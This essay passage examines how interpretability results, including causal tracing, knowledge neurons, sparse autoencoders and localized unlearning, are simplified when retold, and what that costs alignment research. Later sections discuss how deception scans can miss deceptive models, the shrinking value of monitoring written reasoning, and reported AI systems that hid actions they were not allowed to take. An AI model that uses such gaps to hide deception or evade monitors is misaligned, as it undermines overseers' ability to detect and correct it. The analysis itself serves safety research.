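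*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* gives the fairest account of the criticism, citing it for the point that the components most involved in recalling a fact "need not be the most effective locations to edit". On this account, tracing is still evidence about recall but doesn't establish where to edit.

Benz and colleagues are just as fair in their text, where they call the best layer to edit "largely unrelated" to the traced one. But in their heading they call causal tracing "a poor predictor for knowledge localization", whereas Hase and colleagues called it a reasonable localization method. The heading refers to Benz and colleagues' own examples, in which rewording a sentence moved the trace. Even from these examples, they conclude only that tracing may not work at the level of a single layer. Someone skimming the headings would miss this limit, and might attribute the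 broader claim to Hase and colleagues because the passage cites them in support.

Niu and colleagues, who are critics themselves, give the strangest retelling. In their overview of earlier work, they write that Hase and colleagues concluded that mechanistic understanding "reveals insights on the consequences of model editing". This is an error rather than a simplification, since the paper concludes nearly the opposite. In their own conclusion, Niu and colleagues correctly quote the paper's statement that better understanding "may not always translate to insights" about changing a model's behaviour. They object to this claim because they expect a fuller mechanistic account to give better control. Judging by the broader impacts section of their paper, Hase and colleagues would probably agree.

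Oskin (2026) is a borderline case, writing in *Through the Looking Glass* that tracing "predicts almost nothing" about where editing succeeds. This is a good summary of what Hase and colleagues measured, and slightly milder than their abstract. But quoted alone, the phrase omits that they compared individual facts in two fairly small models. In tests by Datta and colleagues, traces averaged over many facts did better than random choice. The phrase is therefore fair for someone changing one fact, but it could mislead someone choosing a single layer for a whole model.

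Oskin dismisses tracing briskly but is very optimistic about finding and editing the right components by another method. In a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, Oskin found that 53 components (single neurons or attention channels) carried 90% of a prediction. Keeping just eight of them at that position and setting the rest to zero still produced the same word. Oskin also wrote a new association into one spare neuron, which moved the intended word from 578th place in the model's ranking to first and made the model's general predictions only about 0.25% worse.

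### A refutation that few people claim

Niu and colleagues concluded that the knowledge neuron thesis is "at best, an oversimplification", which a writer could easily turn into a refutation. They argue that MLP layers "do not store knowledge", but in the same sentence they say that the layers store patterns of word use. Quoting only the first half would turn a dispute about what to call these patterns into a denial that the layers store anything.

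Calling "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" a refutation would also leave out what it confirmed. Dai and colleagues' method does find something, even if "knowledge" is the wrong word for it. The paper reports neurons with consistent effects on grammar and describes them as "spots with a high information concentration", although the rest of the model still determines the final output.

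Writers seem to neglect this critique more than they exaggerate it. Envisioning's glossary summarizes it fairly, but the two 2026 surveys leave it out where they describe knowledge neurons.

### The end of sparse autoencoders

Others have retold the March 2025 announcement by Smith and colleagues more freely than any other negative result. Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and that SAEs would remain "a tool in our toolkit". They called their results on detecting harmful requests "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other teams' negative results and the lack of convincing successes also influenced them. They were still quite negative about SAEs. They thought researchers had probably put too much into the method and that it might never transform the field.

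One detail slightly favours SAEs. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, and SAE features helped the team notice irrelevant differences in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the simple probe that won might have learned to look for brackets. The team acknowledged that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", though they thought they could have found the problem without SAEs.

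Several writers have since described the decision, including Peng and colleagues in their defence of SAEs as a tool for discovery, Astral Codex Ten in a history for general readers, and the blogger agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) opens with the decision. The article has two versions with the same date, one on the AI Frontiers website and one in its newsletter.

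| Retelling | Wording | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | The team "would deprioritize research into SAEs" | Mostly, but "fundamental" and "for the moment" have gone |
| AI Frontiers, website | The researchers were "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders" | Mostly, with the same losses |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott, newsletter | Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability" | No, one method has become a whole field |
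| agarriga | The team "were stopping work on them" | No, a lower priority has become an end |
| Astral Codex Ten | Researchers "abandoned the hope of One True Technique" | Yes for this team, but too broad for researchers in general |

The team had listed new directions within interpretability, such as comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The newsletter's version matters most because a policymaker who read it could conclude that a leading laboratory had lost faith in reverse-engineering models.

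People who are not hostile to a method can also overstate a negative result about it. agarriga complains that people now say SAEs "don't work" and calls this "an overcorrection", but overstates the announcement that helped to cause it by writing that the team was "starting to work on probes instead". Smith and colleagues praised probes as monitors that need little compute, but did not list them among their new directions.

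Peng and colleagues write that the DeepMind team acted "in response to" two studies, which leaves out the team's own experiment. One of the two, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that SAEs did no better than simple methods at detecting concepts. Two members of the DeepMind team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, co-wrote that paper. Its experiments were different from DeepMind's, but counting them as the verdicts of two separate teams overstates their independence. Kantamneni and colleagues also wrote that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks".

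In December 2025, nine months after the announcement, the DeepMind team released a large new set of SAEs and related tools for every layer of ten models in the Gemma 3 family. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that fundamental research on SAEs was no longer a priority, but said the team hoped others would find the tools useful. The release is hard to reconcile with the claim that the team had stopped working on SAEs, though it doesn't show that SAEs work any better than the team had found.

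Forum users also pass on these shorter versions. *SAE vs. RepE* reproduces most of Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph on SAEs without strengthening the wording, but its readers are two steps from the original and don't learn that the team plans to keep using SAEs. Another post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, refers to the "SAE = dead salmon news", an allusion to a well-known brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The poster expected the bad news to be "overblown", so even people who doubt a slogan may help to spread it.

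### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-author Laura Hiscott criticize much more than SAEs. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer models into understandable parts, rests on a mistaken assumption. They compare large models to other complex systems such as the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, but a useful explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp. Shortening it leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

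This last argument is probably their best, because it would hold even if every method improved. An explanation that covers 99% of a model's behaviour could still miss the behaviour that a safety test is meant to find.

They also argue from the field's record. New findings have "routinely generated short-term excitement", they write, but "none have stood the test of time". They give five examples:

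- **Feature visualizations** seemed to show neurons in image classifiers responding to things such as whiskers, but many of these neurons also respond to unrelated things.
- **Saliency maps** highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. In one study, they barely changed when random values replaced some of the model's layers.
- **A neuron in BERT** appeared to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset and the pattern vanished.
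- **A study of Chinchilla**, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.
- **SAEs** did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The SAE example matches what Smith and colleagues reported. But the simple baseline was also a probe of the model's activations, so the result counts against one way of dividing up those activations, not against looking inside models. This fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal fairly well, because they favour representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. Hendrycks has used this approach in his own research.

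The saliency example holds for some saliency maps but not all. The article's text refers to saliency maps in general, but the caption under its illustration names only one technique, guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Guided backpropagation failed it, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Hendrycks and Hiscott broadened a negative result, much as survey authors broadened Meng and colleagues' positive one.

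Hendrycks and Hiscott chose their five examples, so the examples can show that excitement is a poor guide, but not that nothing has lasted. Their text is also more careful and moderate than their headings. They describe the Chinchilla results as "mixed" in a section called "High Investment, No Returns", and they recommend spending less on mechanistic interpretability, not abandoning it.

### Potts and Nanda

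Christopher Potts of Stanford University wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) as a discussion paper for a meeting that Anthropic and the company Goodfire organised. He replies to sceptics in general, without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He advises people to "proceed claim by claim" instead of dismissing a whole field, and he follows this advice in the paper.

He rejects the claim that models are too complex to understand. People designed and built them, he argues, so they ought to be easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. He answers the claim that interpretability has not improved AI with examples, such as the discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, which he says led to better designs for another kind of language model. This is a reasonable answer to "none have stood the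 test of time". But he also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which is much broader than what Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticising. Almost any improvement could count as a success under that definition.

Potts finds it much harder to answer the sceptical claim that interpretability is not helping with safety. His example is GPT-4o, which had become extremely flattering to its users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts writes that he still doesn't have "a success story to point to" on safety. If he had to judge a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later, when he expects such tests to start failing.

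His method therefore leads him to agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott about the safety record so far, but to disagree about what to do next. A retelling that presented him only as the field's defender would leave out that agreement, which is his most useful concession.

Neel Nanda's position is narrower than either of theirs. He thinks interpretability is useful but will not reliably find deceptive AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, writes that Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but no longer does. In Wiblin's summary, identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, if other techniques fill the gaps.

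Shortening Nanda's view that interpretability can't reliably find deceptive AI to "interpretability can't find deceptive AI" changes its meaning. If a method caught 90 of every 100 deceptive models, developers would be foolish to ignore it, or to release a model only because it had passed. The shortened version leaves out the 90 models the method would catch.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks that stand in for them. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Someone could retell that result as a failure or a success of interpretability,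 depending on whether they count steering as part of it.

### Do positive, negative or newer claims gain most?

Nobody seems to have measured how criticisms of interpretability findings are simplified in retelling. Joshi and colleagues graded the wording of original papers, not of retellings. The nearest measurements are citation counts from other fields, such as Greenberg's, which mostly suggest that positive findings are cited more often than negative ones. But these counts don't measure whether people exaggerate the results they cite.

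Specialists may be pulled somewhat in the other direction. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts writes that interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing" about minor setbacks than people in any other field of AI. This is one researcher's impression, but researchers who worry about setbacks are also likely to talk about them.

How new a claim is seems to matter more in blogs and newsletters than in surveys. According to agarriga, researchers were very excited about SAEs in 2023 and 2024, and people now say that SAEs don't work. Surveys from 2026 still present the original claims about facts and features more prominently than the challenges to them. So a claim's prominence may depend more on the kind of document than on whether the claim is positive or negative, though there are too few cases here to show this.

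A better test would take several findings and their main challenges, collect every document that cites either, and ask raters who don't know the authors to grade each retelling against the original. Sorting the grades by date and type of document would distinguish a preference for favorable results from one for recent results.

Raters would need to watch for qualifications about time, which are especially common in negative results. Smith and colleagues wrote "for the moment", Kantamneni and colleagues wrote about "current SAEs", and Korznikov and colleagues limited their conclusion to SAEs "in their current state". If a summary drops these words, a finding about the SAEs of 2025 becomes a claim about SAEs in general, which a better design could make false.

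## What the simplification costs alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The complaint that simplified interpretability claims harm this work is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Simplified claims circulate.
2. Researchers, developers or officials act on them.
3. They would have acted better on the qualified claims.
4. So safety work suffers.

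Surveys and reading lists give good evidence for the first premise. The next two need evidence beyond a comparison of texts. People can repeat a careless sentence for years without basing any decision on it, and someone who does act on it might have done the same after reading the careful version. Officials can also ignore a careless claim, as the House of Lords committee did with the claim that the black-box problem had been solved.

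### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge, such as a person's address or how to build a weapon. Privacy laws in Europe and California give people a right to have their data deleted, but retraining a large model without that data is too expensive. If models kept each fact in a known place, a developer could change the weights there and leave the rest alone. This approach is called localized unlearning, and it is where one would most expect the storage claim to have caused harm.

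In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared random selection with three methods of choosing which weights to change. They trained LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make each model forget 10% of them and keep the rest. Each method scored the value vectors (the output weights of individual neurons in the MLP layers) by their relevance to the unwanted answers, and the researchers changed only the top 10%.

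A model can forget everything by breaking down, so a fair test has to compare what it loses with what it keeps. Lee and colleagues blended the weights of the original and the changed model in steps of 5%, producing a series from barely changed to heavily changed. They measured how much of an answer each model could complete by itself. A model that needs the first three words of a ten-word answer before it gets the rest right scores about 0.7. Plotting forgetting against retention gives a curve, and the area under it would be 1 for a method that removed all the unwanted answers and nothing else. A second score measures forgetting at the point where the model's general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. This score is negative, and closer to zero is better.

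| Weights changed | LLaMA: area | LLaMA: second score | OLMo: area | OLMo: second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −20.37 | – | −21.10 |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Chosen by Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best in every column, although WAGLE's area for LLaMA was within the normal variation between random runs. In two follow-up tests, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random choice but a worse second score.

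The three methods may have picked the wrong weights. To test whether the right ones would help, Lee and colleagues trained a model on the answers it was supposed to keep, then taught it the other answers by changing only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then tried to make it forget those answers by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across two models, four unlearning techniques and two scores, changing the original vectors scored better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. No difference was statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.3. With five runs per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the areas differed by 0.018 or less on average.

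Lee and colleagues worked in an artificial setting, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to ordinary training, which changes every weight in a model. They also looked only at MLP layers because they assumed, citing Meng and colleagues among others, that models store knowledge mainly in those layers, so even in this test of localization they took part of the storage claim for granted.

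### Did the storage claim lead researchers there?

If the storage claim misled the people who designed these methods, their papers should give it as a reason. The clearest case is MemFlex. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) write that work on localization in model editing inspired the method, and they cite both Dai and Meng. They mention the debate over knowledge neurons but describe causal tracing without caveat. They do not cite the reply by Hase and colleagues, which had been public for about eighteen months.

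Still, MemFlex works out how training would change each part of the model, rather than tracing facts or assuming that they are in the middle layers. It selects parts where forgetting the unwanted knowledge requires a large change, in a different direction from the change needed to keep the rest.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, cite Hase and colleagues and argue that nobody had a precise way of choosing weights for unlearning. They soften the result a little, writing that tracing "cannot precisely predict" which layers matter most, when Hase and colleagues had found almost no relation. They conclude that the field needs a better localization method, and assume that good unlearning "requires a sense of locality". The Activations method comes from a paper whose title is a question about whether localization methods really localize anything. Lee and colleagues say the method rests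 on the idea that MLP layers work as key-value memories.

This only weakly supports the second premise. Only one of the three papers cites the ROME work as an inspiration, and none of the methods uses tracing results to choose which layer to edit. All three are based on a broader belief that there is a right place to edit. ROME's fame may have strengthened that belief, but it is also a common-sense idea.

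A missing control is better evidence that the simplification has harmed research. MemFlex did well in its first tests. In one, LLaMA-2 7B had to forget private details and keep public ones, and MemFlex averaged 82.4% across the two goals, against 78.2% for the next best method. Tian and colleagues credit this to "precisely localizing critical regions". But they compared MemFlex with methods that update all trainable parameters, so the benefit could have come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which. Changing a random subset of the same size would have distinguished the two explanations, and Hase and colleagues' result was a reason to try it. When Lee and colleagues did, the random subset did better. However, they had adapted MemFlex to choose value vectors, so they were not testing quite the same method.

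The challenge to ROME came within a year, but it seems to have reached unlearning researchers unevenly. Tian and colleagues were apparently unaware of it in July 2024, while Jia and colleagues knew of it by that October. A year later, *SIMU* (2025) still listed ROME's tracing as a way to find the layers that matter for unlearning, without mentioning the challenge there. By September 2026, the distinction had appeared in a title. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of which weights to update as a separate question and examines whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds. Researchers may be right to keep proposing localized methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026).

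### When the knowledge comes back

ROME is the best counterexample to the third premise. It changed a model's answers about thousands of individual facts, even though the argument for where to edit was weak. If Meng and colleagues had believed only the qualified claim, that middle MLP layers affect recall in GPT-2 XL, they might never have tried to write a fact into one matrix. The simplified claim did no obvious harm to people who want to change a model's answers.

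Removing a fact from a model is hard because the model can stop giving an answer and still contain it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested this with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters so that each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the trainable weights. Three groups' details were to be forgotten and three groups' kept. The researchers therefore knew which weights held each group's details without relying on a localization method.

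The researchers scored each unlearning method by whether it changed the right weights most. The score is the chance that a random weight from the right set changed more than a random weight from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses, even though it almost stopped the model from giving them. The researchers also gave a simple method information about where to find the right weights. It scored 0.915 and was at least as effective at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

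They then tried to recover the addresses by training the models to answer questions about other people. They asked 200 times about each of 100 people whose details had been unlearned, and counted how many had details leak at least once. With MemFlex and AlphaEdit (a descendant of ROME), details leaked for many of these people. They leaked for fewer people with SimNPO, and for the fewest with the method that was given the location. For phone numbers and driver's licences, though, SimNPO did just as well as that method.

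Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that locating the details precisely leads to real erasure. They are probably right that it helps, but their method differs from SimNPO in technique as well as in which weights it edits. Running the same simple technique on a random 15% of the weights would show how much of the difference is due to location. The test also disadvantages AlphaEdit, which edits only certain MLP layers, because the details were scattered at random over most of the model.

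Lee and colleagues found that location made no difference, but they didn't try to make a model relearn what it had lost. Both results can be true if location matters little for stopping a model from giving an answer but more for keeping that answer from coming back. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they retrained edited models on half of the removed facts.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* has itself been simplified. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, reports it as showing that changing randomly chosen regions works "equally well". This is accurate for what Lee and colleagues measured, but a company that took it as advice might stop caring where it edits, and delete a customer's address in a way that a little retraining would undo. A company that believed the older claim, that a fact is stored in particular weights, would at least look for the right weights, although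 it would probably not find them with current tools. For removing data, then, the simplified criticism could do more harm than the simplified claim. Boglioni and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

### From "none found" to "none"

Wrongly concluding that a model is safe could do more harm than a failed deletion. Suppose a developer searches a new model for signs of deception and reports, "None of the features we had labelled as deception was active on our test prompts, in the one layer we examined." In what looks like ordinary editing, a summary shortens this to "no deception feature was found", and a briefing then shortens that to "no deception".

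How much this matters depends on how much the search could detect. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive. The percentages are invented, though 60% is also roughly the share of London boroughs for which researchers found features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Condition for catching a deceptive model | Models the audit could still catch |
|---|---|
| The model is deceptive | 100 |
| The SAE has a feature for its kind of deception (60%) | 60 |
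| Reviewers recognise what the feature means (80%) | 48 |
| The feature is active during the test (90%) | 43 |

The audit catches 43 of the 100 deceptive models and passes the other 57. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 honest models, it passes the remaining 855. About 6% of the 912 models that pass are then deceptive. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 6%, which is useful, but reporting it as "no deception" implies that the chance is zero.

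Running more prompts helps only with the last condition. Even after a million prompts, an auditor would still miss the 52 deceptive models for which the SAE has no feature for their kind of deception, or has one that nobody recognises. If the SAE lacks the right feature, a thousand clean results all have that same cause, so they are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The second condition is also harder to check than it looks. Joshi and colleagues point out that a written explanation that predicts where a feature is active doesn't confirm what the feature does in the model. A feature labelled "deception" might be active on stories about liars but inactive when the model itself lies. In their own example, changing some of a model's internal activity makes it refuse harmful requests in a test, but this doesn't show that it will refuse when someone finds a new way to ask.

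Barez and colleagues warn that partial understanding can create false confidence across the whole field, and that safety guarantees built on it may fail unexpectedly. This can have done harm so far only if somebody relied on an interpretability scan that found no problems. The obvious place to look for such reliance is in risk reports, where developers argue that a model is safe enough to use.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR lists as its public evidence the report, the model's system card (the document that describes its tests), outside research, measurements of how long a task the model can complete, and early results from other evaluations. It does not list interpretability separately, but interpretability could still have played a part through the system card or the material that Anthropic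 shared privately.

There is even less evidence about whether Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 relied on interpretability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi highlights problems such as agents that ran without monitoring and training that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. None of the commentary's headings mention interpretability, but they are weak evidence of what the report itself relied on.

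Neither case shows a developer declaring a model safe because nobody had found a deception feature. Anthropic's interpretability team also seems to know the limits of its tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that tools for turning a model's internal activity into text already support monitors the company runs, but are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

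False assurance is therefore a plausible harm that has not yet been recorded. It could soon become more likely. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to give more weight to what they find inside their models, and the difference between "none found" and "none" will matter more.

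### Two laboratories change course

At worst, simplified findings could lead alignment researchers to spend years on the wrong thing. Two of the leading interpretability teams have changed direction since 2025, which could suggest that they had believed the simplified claims they used to publicize their own work.

Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) and said it chooses problems partly by what it is better placed to do than others. Anthropic's team announced its own shift a year later and now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

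Much of Anthropic's explanation concerns changes in the world. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, so somebody has to investigate why. Anthropic also cites the decline of visible reasoning. These would be good reasons for a change even if SAEs had worked perfectly. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, which is a scientific disappointment but doesn't mean anyone was misled.

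Disappointing results seem to have mattered more at Google DeepMind. The team had seen simple probes outperform SAEs, and Nanda attributed the change partly to the study in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

Ordinary scientific failure explains these bets better than simplified claims do. The people who made the bets had written many of the qualifications themselves, and a team that warns that its dictionaries are incomplete and then trains larger ones knows it is taking a risk. Neither laboratory is likely to have chosen differently in 2023 if everyone had written "more monosemantic than neurons" instead of "monosemantic".

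Simplified claims are more likely to have influenced people further from the experiments, such as students choosing a subject or funders choosing a project. If the field did put too much effort into SAEs, as Smith and colleagues suspected, some of the excess may have come from people who knew the method mainly through headlines and reading lists. Nobody seems to have asked these people what influenced their choices.

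Bold, simple claims may also have helped research by attracting people to test them. Hase, Niu, Heap and Korznikov and their colleagues all chose well-known targets, and Lee and colleagues modelled their title on that of Hase and colleagues. This supports making bold claims more than it supports dropping qualifications, because a claim has to be precise before anyone can test it. Meng and colleagues gave critics something to check when they named a module, a range of layers and a token position. The bolder claim that "language models store facts in their MLP layers" is much harder to refute. Tests also help only if people hear about them, and the contrary results in Greenberg's medical case were hardly cited.

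The new approach could lead to simplifications too, since it is easy to shorten "this worked on our test task" to "this works". Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers will still need causal reasoning to say when success on a test task should carry over to anything else.

### What would count as a measured cost

A harm from simplification is plausible if every step leading to it could have happened. To measure that harm, researchers would need a decision, evidence of what the people who made it believed, and a way to tell what they would have done if they had been given the qualified claim. None of the three cases has all of these.

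The effect of simplification is easiest to measure in unlearning, because researchers could run a controlled experiment. They could ask 200 engineers to each remove an email address from one of Boglioni and colleagues' models. Half would first read that language models store facts in their middle layers, and the other half would read the same sentence with the challenge to that claim added. The researchers would then retrain each model and see whether the address came back. If it came back for 30 engineers in the first group and 20 in the second, the simplified sentence would account for 10 of the first group's failures, and the other 20 would be due to the difficulty of the task. A third group could read the short version of Lee and colleagues' result, to test whether simplified criticism does more damage.

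Existing papers could provide an easier test. Someone could collect studies of localized unlearning and check whether those that cite Hase and colleagues are more likely to compare their method with a random choice of weights. A difference would be suggestive at best, since careful researchers probably read more and run more controls.

Developers could say in each risk report how their conclusion would change without the interpretability evidence. If it would not change, a feature that the interpretability work missed cannot have done much harm. If a release depended on a clean scan and the model later turned out to be deceptive, the report would show how much the decision had relied on the scan. Investigators would still have to find out whether the people who approved the release had understood what the scan covered.

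The effect on research effort is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what researchers would have worked on if abstracts in 2023 had been more careful. Grant proposals might help, since applicants have to explain in them why their project deserves money. Greenberg found distorted citations in such proposals, but this did not show that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.
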